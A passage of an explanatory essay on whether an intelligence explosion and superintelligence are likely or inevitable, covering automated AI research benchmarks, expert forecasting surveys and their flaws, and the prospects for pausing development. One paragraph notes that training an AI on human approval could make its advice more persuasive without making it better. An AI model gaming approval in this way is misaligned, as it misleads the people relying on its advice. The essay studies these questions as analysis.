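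The computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thought much faster still couldn't play chess. He also argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving performance on it. A champion sprinter, for instance, may know nothing about training other sprinters.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar objection to the economic models. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible, and distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per unit of compute. Reducing the compute a weak system needs increases the amount of research, but not necessarily the share of tasks it can do. Ord adds that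 many models of an intelligence explosion describe a labour explosion, in which the same chips run ever more researchers of the same quality.

The objection is strong against the claim that a mediocre system will become brilliant by running faster, but much weaker against a system that can already do a good researcher's work. Good researchers achieve more with more time and more colleagues, and they can look for ways to make the next system better rather than merely cheaper. Walsh's point about training sprinters means that high scores in mathematics or law cannot settle the matter, so the relevant evidence is how well AI does AI research.

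### Experiments that need chips and time

A million automated researchers would still have to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI made research labor plentiful but the supply of chips stayed fixed, the automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

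In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments. The answer depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, the shortage may not hold back progress. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

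There is some evidence that small experiments miss important improvements. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that better algorithms had cut the cost of pretraining by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year at the largest scale. But researchers already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better researchers might learn to do so more often.

Automating only part of the work can produce a short burst of progress. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. Total cost falls by nearly half, but further progress then depends on the other process. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that rising difficulty can end a period of self-amplification. It also finds that when organisations share improvements, the whole field can be self-amplifying even if no single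 organisation is.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) covers research outside software as well as the money that a growing economy can spend on research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks from unautomated work do not prevent this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. However, the simulation starts from full automation of software research, which no company has achieved.

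AI could also improve chips and help produce more of them, but much more slowly than it could improve software, because factories take longer to build than programs. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50 percent that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration, about 65 percent for better chip technology alone, and 80 percent for producing more chips. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they show why acceleration could still come later if the software loop failed to sustain it.

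### Judging work that people cannot do

An AI that improves itself also needs to know which changes are improvements. In chess, it can test a change by playing the new version against the old one. Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable test of general intelligence that works above the human level and can be scaled up quickly. They think self-improvement might stall or degenerate without one.

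For example, suppose an AI proposes a new way to train models to give strategic advice. People can check whether the advice sounds sensible, but they may not recognise advice that is better than any they could give. Training on their approval could then make the advice more persuasive without making it better. Waiting to see whether the advice works is more reliable, but it might take years. This problem is smaller for AI research itself, where many results, such as a reduction in the compute needed to train a model, are quick to check.

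### AI research by AI in 2026

Companies already report a lot of automation. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. The estimate measures how much work AI does but doesn't show whether that work limits progress.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a more direct test. It was designed to measure how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results, separately from how well it writes code. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and reported what happened. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret. In an example that they did not use in the test, the task is to choose which web pages in nine languages to train a small language model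 on.

Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt became the standard. The main measure was how much less compute a model needed to get the same result:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{chip hours the expert needed}}{\text{chip hours the model needed}}$$

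Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

The quality of the models' final results, relative to the expert's, improved much more slowly. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Reaching an expert's result sooner is valuable, but it is different from going far beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most of the better ones combined or modified published methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human submissions didn't either, so the test may have left too little room for invention.

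The tasks came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but we would expect it if evaluation is a bottleneck.

Their result could change the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which did not include gains from choosing better experiments. If the recent trend held in real laboratories, each point on the index would make experimental compute about 15 percent more productive. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that progress would then keep accelerating on its own under most of the plausible assumptions, if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to people, this would happen only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all if experiments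 took more than about 30 percent of spending.

AI has beaten people at other parts of research too. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did, and that in some situations they predict more accurately which research ideas will succeed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions made by people and by its models. The models released in 2025 beat the people half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time.

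AI still struggles with other parts of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest human researchers first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result.

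AI's ability to do open-ended research, where nobody has defined success in advance, is harder to test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay that draws on two case studies, argues that the benchmarks people cite when they say self-improvement is imminent cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving, because every task came with a fixed problem. Another benchmark, *TASTE* (2026) by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. It scores models against experts' preferences, not against how the research turned out, so a model could lose marks for a correct judgment if the experts were wrong.

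These results are compatible because they cover different parts of research. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how efficiently a model improves a score on a problem that someone else has chosen. Debugging requires finding out why something went wrong, and open-ended research requires deciding what to ask and what would count as an answer. An AI can be better than experts at improving a score and worse at the rest. The evidence is also thin, since Jaffe and Sherburn used eight tasks and the essay on open-ended research relies on two case studies.

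*An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares research to a harvest in which AI quickly takes the lowest fruit. The post describes automated research by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, in which the successful changes were mostly small adjustments to settings. If AI mostly contributes changes like these, the boost will be large at first and then shrink, and *k* could be positive for a while before turning negative. A fundamentally new method could make more easy improvements possible, but Jaffe and Sherburn found no case in which AI had invented one. AI has produced new constructions in mathematics, though, which is a reason not to assume that it won't invent such a method.

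### Faster progress in some abilities than others

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not produce superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones needed for most other work. The acceleration needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore become vastly better than people at programming, mathematics and making AI more efficient, while improving slowly at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty, where feedback is slow and success is hard to define.

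Progress on a narrow goal could still lead to broader abilities. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that lets models learn from very few examples and keep learning after release. Those models could then learn a job by doing it, which today's models do poorly.

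## What do experts and forecasters expect, and how reliable are they?

None of these arguments establishes when AI would reach human-level intelligence, so researchers have been asking experts since at least 1972. That year Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and fewer than a fifth expected computers to reach adult human level within 20 years. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 41 percent of those who voted said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said it would take more than 50 years.

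### Müller and Bostrom's survey

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) collected those results and ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They used the term "high-level machine intelligence" for AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which such AI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, assuming science continued without major disruption. They also estimated the chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years after such AI exists. The last two columns of the table give median answers.

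| Group | Replies | Response rate | Even chance of high-level AI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 75% |

The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences made up 42 percent of the sample, and every other group's median was 2048 or later. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that people who choose to work on AGI might be expected to think it is near.

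Individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 153 years. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers pulled the mean to 2081. Four percent said the chance of high-level AI would never reach 50 percent, and 16.5 percent said it would never reach 90 percent. Müller and Bostrom left these "never" answers out of their averages.

The answers a survey offers can also affect its headline result. In 2016 Oren Etzioni asked 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years" and 25 percent chose "never". Etzioni added these together and concluded that 92.5 percent thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. But someone who expected it in 2045 would have had to choose "more than 25 years".

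### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running survey is by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which questions people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15 percent. It set a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom, requiring machines to be able to do every task without help, and to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10 percent chance of this by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

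| Year asked | Who answered | What machines must do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2019 | AI researchers, in a separate survey | Every or almost every task | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |

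The date barely moved for six years, then moved 13 years closer in the 14 months during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers. Its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes their view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29 percent of respondents to the 2016 survey thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct. Half thought it was unlikely to be, and the rest put the odds at about even.

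### One event, two dates

Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than for every task. This makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to the time needed for deployment. But the question was about when occupations could be automated, not when employers would automate them. A more likely reason is that people who were asked this question first had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon, and may have been thinking about harder cases when they reached the general question. Neither answer is obviously more accurate. The researchers may have had no settled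 opinion and formed one only when asked.

Even with a single definition, how the question is asked can shift the result by 10 to 15 years. Some respondents named the year when the chance would reach 50 percent, while others gave the chance of it happening within a fixed number of years, which tends to produce later dates. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's three answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that both steps require judgement calls, so the 2047 forecast depends partly on the method.

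### Who answers

Low response rates matter more if the people who replied hold different opinions from those who did not. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys may attract junior people with less email to answer, or people keen to make their voices heard. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes bias from traits like seniority less likely, but they could not check the opinions of people who never replied.

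*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39 percent of American adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 percent of staff at Anthropic. The staff know more about the newest models, but people who expect AI to change the world are also more likely to apply for a job there. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project reports that people who chose to enter a public forecasting exercise about 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task.

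### Forecasts in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, along with superforecasters. In spring 2026 its organisers defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost at most five times as much as human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrived by then, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

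Comparing LEAP's 2050 with the 2023 survey's 2047 doesn't show whether experts have stopped moving their dates earlier, because the two groups contain different people and LEAP's definition leaves out physical work. LEAP also asks when most of its panellists will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it is first built.

Surveying the same people again is a better way to measure change. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of people who had also answered in 2016. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, although the sample was too small for the shift to be statistically significant. The 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 slightly raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

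Predictions on forecasting platforms have moved much further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) puts the central estimates of prediction markets and compute-trend models in the 2030s. On Metaculus, the predicted wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five years as of 2025, even where the definition included robotics.

The shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that in April Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able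 to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, had given even odds of automated researchers before 2029.

Their main reason was METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so their reasoning depends heavily on one rough number. Even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given the observed speed-up a probability below 4 percent. They deserve credit for saying so, but a model that has just underestimated the speed-up could also overestimate it in future.

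Many researchers have nevertheless become reluctant to name anything AI cannot do. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic writes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure will stay out of reach for long. A researcher who cannot name such a task can still expect AGI to take until 2050, because there may be obstacles they have not identified.

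### What a median date leaves out

A median date says very little about whether superintelligence is inevitable or impossible. Here are three imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Chance of never | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 100% | 0% | 2050 |
| Ben | 50% | 55% | 45% | 2050 |
| Carla | 45% | 50% | 50% | 2100 |

Anna and Ben give the same median date for the arrival of superintelligence, but Anna is certain it is coming and Ben thinks it quite likely never will. Carla holds almost the same view as Ben, yet her median date differs from his by 50 years.

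The LEAP result has the same problem. Its median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert considers 80 percent likely. Multiplying that 80 percent by the 50 percent chance the median represents gives a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The same adjustment gives a 60 percent chance by 2065, so AGI would become more likely than not around 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but summarizing the result as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would put their forecast several years too early.

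Averages can also describe a view that nobody holds. Suppose five experts are sure that AGI will arrive in 2030, and five are sure it will arrive in 2100. The combined chance that it has arrived stays at 50 percent for the 70 years in between, so one person's change of mind could move the median by decades. Real opinions are less divided, but in 2023 the middle half of the answers about automating every occupation ran from around 2045 to some time after 2120.

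LEAP had to correct a related mistake. In 2025 its organisers asked what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that events had most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, and the first version of their report described this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who was certain that 23 percent of colleagues would choose that scenario would also have answered 23 percent. The organisers changed the wording after critics pointed this out, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

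Even a unanimous forecast would not show that superintelligence was inevitable, because the forecast could depend on the assumption that AI development will continue. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed, and Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

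### Famous errors

People on both sides of the debate like to quote experts who were confident and wrong. Among the enthusiasts' predictions, the Dartmouth proposal expected too much from one summer's work. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had been at Dartmouth, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

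The sceptics' best-known error is Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. He was partly right, because the methods of splitting atoms available then used far more energy than they released, but he failed to allow for a method that nobody had thought of yet. Another often-cited example is Richard Woolley, the British Astronomer Royal, who called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, a year before the first satellite and 13 years before astronauts landed on the Moon. But Woolley was partly objecting that nobody would pay for it, and the Future of Life Institute quotes him as dismissing interplanetary travel, and no person has yet been to another planet.

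We cannot tell from these stories how often experts are wrong, because people remember them for the experts' mistakes. If 950 of a thousand confident expert predictions came true, the other fifty could still fill a book. Few people quote the physicists who dismissed cold fusion in 1989, because they were right. The errors do show that an expert's certainty, such as Rodney Brooks's, is not proof, but not whether sceptics or enthusiasts are more often mistaken.

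### Forecasts that someone kept score of

A fairer test uses forecasts collected before their outcomes were known. Several recent sets can now be checked, and most of their forecasts of AI's abilities were too cautious.

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to first solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. On the LEAP panel in 2025, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30 percent (Wladawsky-Berger 2025). Two of these problems were solved within two years of the survey. OpenAI published its AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis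 followed in November. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, predicted such results in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy" at the time.

Programming forecasts were also too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, a model scored 33 percent, although on a batch of problems that may have been easier than later ones. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts expected AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. Before that survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

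By contrast, four of the five predictions settled by September in the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had failed, all because they were too optimistic. Among them were Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would soon be obsolete. The ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so, like the famous errors, they are not a representative sample. Todd found that what company leaders expected within six months usually happened within six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered wild, also predicted slightly too much progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

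These results are a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that AI will fail a particular test for decades, and to expect typical forecasts to somewhat underestimate how fast test scores will rise. But nearly all the forecasts cover the same two years of unusually fast progress, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to dozens. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

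Accurate forecasts of next year's test scores are also weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted about as accurately as people who expected it later. The two groups largely agree about how fast scores will rise but disagree about whether higher scores will soon lead to machines that can do everything else, which their forecasts have not yet tested.

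## If superintelligence can be built, must it be?

Almost every forecast of superintelligence assumes that people will go on trying to build it. Many people consider this assumption safe because they don't think anyone could stop the attempt. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. It would be enormously valuable to whoever built it.
3. Many companies and governments therefore want it.
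4. None of them can stop all the others.
5. So sooner or later someone will build it.

Since the brain is a physical system, it is hard to deny that superintelligence is possible in principle. The argument that it must be built depends on what people want and what they can prevent one another from doing, and is much less secure.

### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gave a careful version of the idea, which he called the technological completion conjecture. He proposed that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", as long as "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease".

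He thought that even if people neglect a technology, it becomes easier to develop as instruments and general knowledge improve, until a tiny effort is enough. For example, an international project took 13 years and almost $3 billion to read the first human genome, but a laboratory can now read one in a day or so for less than $1,000.

Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. A permanent and effective ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail is assuming what they are trying to prove.

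The conjecture also contains no dates, and Bostrom added that people who obtain a capability need not use it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. This precedent is less reassuring for superintelligence, because building one is the only sure way to show that you can.

### Eventually and soon

In *On Inevitability*, the software engineer Fernando Borretti (2026) says he thinks the word "inevitable" misleads people because it sets no time limit. He points out that almost anything will happen given enough time, including human extinction. People therefore go from the plausible claim that machines will outthink humans within a million years to the conclusion that we might as well build such machines now, though nobody treats the certainty of their own death as a reason to die now. He suggests always attaching a number of years to the word.

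A small calculation shows how much the number of years matters. Suppose there is a constant chance *q* each year that someone builds a superintelligence. The chance that it happens within *n* years is:

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If restraint cut the yearly chance of building superintelligence from 20 percent to 1 percent, the chance within ten years would fall from 89 percent to just under 10 percent. At 1 percent a year, the chance within 500 years would still be over 99 percent. But eventual arrival isn't certain if restraint grows stronger with time. If the yearly chance started at 1 percent and halved every decade, the total chance would never exceed about 18 percent.

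### Few companies and two countries

Borretti objects mainly that very few organisations could build a superintelligence now. He counts two leading companies, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance the technology slightly and keep hiring the same few people from each other. Only the United States and China are competing. By contrast, Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia all once wanted nuclear weapons, and even North Korea built them.

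More than two companies are competing for the lead in AI. SpaceX owns the largest AI data centre in the world, and Google DeepMind is also a competitor. Still, half a dozen companies in two countries would be a small number for governments to watch.

The two countries are also far apart in computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's researchers used the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison, with a 90 percent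 range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger could therefore have about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, even if the figure for Colossus 2 is exact.

One site is an imperfect guide to a country, but chip production shows a similar gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

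American policy helps maintain this gap. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it an amount of computing power it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. U.S. officials can therefore change how many countries are in the race by changing an export rule.

### Falling costs

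The usual reply is that this concentration won't last. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). Methods spread more easily than chips, through published papers, freely available models and researchers who change jobs. Costs are also falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a given computing job drops at least fourfold a year.

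At that rate, a follower with a fourteenth of the leader's capacity could do in about two years what the leader can do now. The leader would have advanced further by then, which matters to anyone who wants to win but doesn't affect whether someone will eventually build a superintelligence. If the first one took a $100 billion training run, and training costs fell equally fast, a similar run five years later would cost about $100 million, which hundreds of companies could afford.

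This is a good reply to Borretti, but it mostly shows that control will get harder if governments wait, not that it is impossible now. The fall in costs also depends partly on the companies that a ban would stop, since their experiments produce many of the better algorithms. It depends on better chips too, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. If governments restricted both the experiments and the machines, costs would fall more slowly, though nobody knows by how much.

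### Racing

Companies and governments might be able to stop developing superintelligence but be afraid to. They could have reason to continue whether or not people would benefit, because a company only has to believe that it would profit, and a government only has to believe that stopping would give its rival an advantage.

Borretti replies that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and neither country wants to destroy itself. The table tests this argument using invented values for what pausing or racing is worth to one country, depending on what its rival does. If either country races, a disaster can happen, which is worth zero to everyone.

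| Chance that a race ends in disaster | This country's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Pause | 3 | 1 |
| 0% | Race | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | Pause | 3 | 0.5 |
| 50% | Race | 2 | 1 |

If racing carries no risk of disaster, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer a mutual pause. If the chance of disaster is 50 percent, a country does best to pause if its rival pauses, but should still race if its rival races. In this example, a mutual pause is worth 3 to each country, and racing while the rival pauses is worth 4 if there is no disaster and 0 if there is. A mutual pause therefore becomes stable once the chance of disaster exceeds 25 percent, because 4 × (1 − 0.25) = 3.

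Borretti is right that no one is forced to race, but his argument depends on both governments being about as worried as he is and each being able to check that the other has stopped. Many analysts see the situation as an ordinary contest. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), for instance, warns that American limits on releasing models could slow innovation and let Chinese rivals win.

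### Technologies that people have held back

In her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts listed valuable technologies that people had slowed or abandoned, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering. She also cited vaccines against group A streptococcus. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about half a million people a year.

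Grace's list shows that people don't always develop whatever is valuable, but most of her cases are delays or restrictions in particular countries. The vaccine trials eventually resumed. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023, but China has more than two dozen under construction, contrary to Borretti's claim that nuclear power is effectively illegal everywhere.

Human cloning comes closer to being a technology that people have actually stopped. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, the only success in 277 attempts, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody has credibly demonstrated human cloning in the thirty years since Dolly. Many countries ban the procedure, but few people want it very much. A clone would be born a baby and need twenty years to grow up, and no company or army would gain much by having the first one.

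Restraint over germline editing, which changes genes that a person's descendants inherit, was easier to break. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists agreed that it would be irresponsible to create babies this way until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. A small team led by the Chinese researcher He Jiankui did so anyway, and in 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls from embryos they had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, which may have deterred others.

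Scientists observed the pause on recombinant DNA much better. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, and researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 researchers met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules matched to the danger of each experiment, which let most of the work go ahead. By 1982 people with diabetes could buy insulin made by modified bacteria. The pause held because the field was small and relied on public money, and nobody had to give up anything for long. It is a precedent for delay, which is all its organisers wanted.

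Nuclear weapons are the closest parallel in military importance. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Making the uranium or plutonium for a bomb takes large plants that inspectors can find. A treaty, sanctions and American promises to defend allies also discouraged many governments, and South Africa dismantled the weapons it had built. These efforts limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but they did not prevent the first bomb, and four countries acquired and kept weapons either after the treaty opened for signature or while staying outside it.

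### How AI differs

Like nuclear weapons, leading AI models require facilities that are hard to hide, which helps anyone trying to control the technology. The buildings used to train these models are so large that Epoch AI can estimate their capacity from satellite images.

Superintelligence is also harder to control than human cloning or plutonium. There has never been much money in cloning, whereas investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. Anyone who cloned a baby would clearly be breaking a rule, but AI companies move towards superintelligence through a series of useful products, and no one can say in advance which training run will go too far. A thief could also copy a finished model onto a set of hard drives, which isn't possible with plutonium.

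Superintelligence may differ most from nuclear weapons and cloning in how much harm a single failure to prevent it could do. The world has survived nine nuclear powers, and a tenth would be dangerous but not necessarily fatal. If the people who fear superintelligence are right, one uncontrolled system could be fatal, so a ban that stopped 99 projects out of 100 might only delay the disaster. Companies and governments that share this fear also have a selfish reason for restraint, which has no equivalent in cloning.

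### Petitions, orders and a shelved model

The broadest public call for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute counts 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon among the signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that five Nobel laureates also signed.

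Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64 percent support for their position and 5 percent for the status quo. The statement has not stopped any project, so it is evidence only that many people want to stop. The prohibition it calls for would last until scientists learned to build superintelligence safely, so it would be permanent if they never did.

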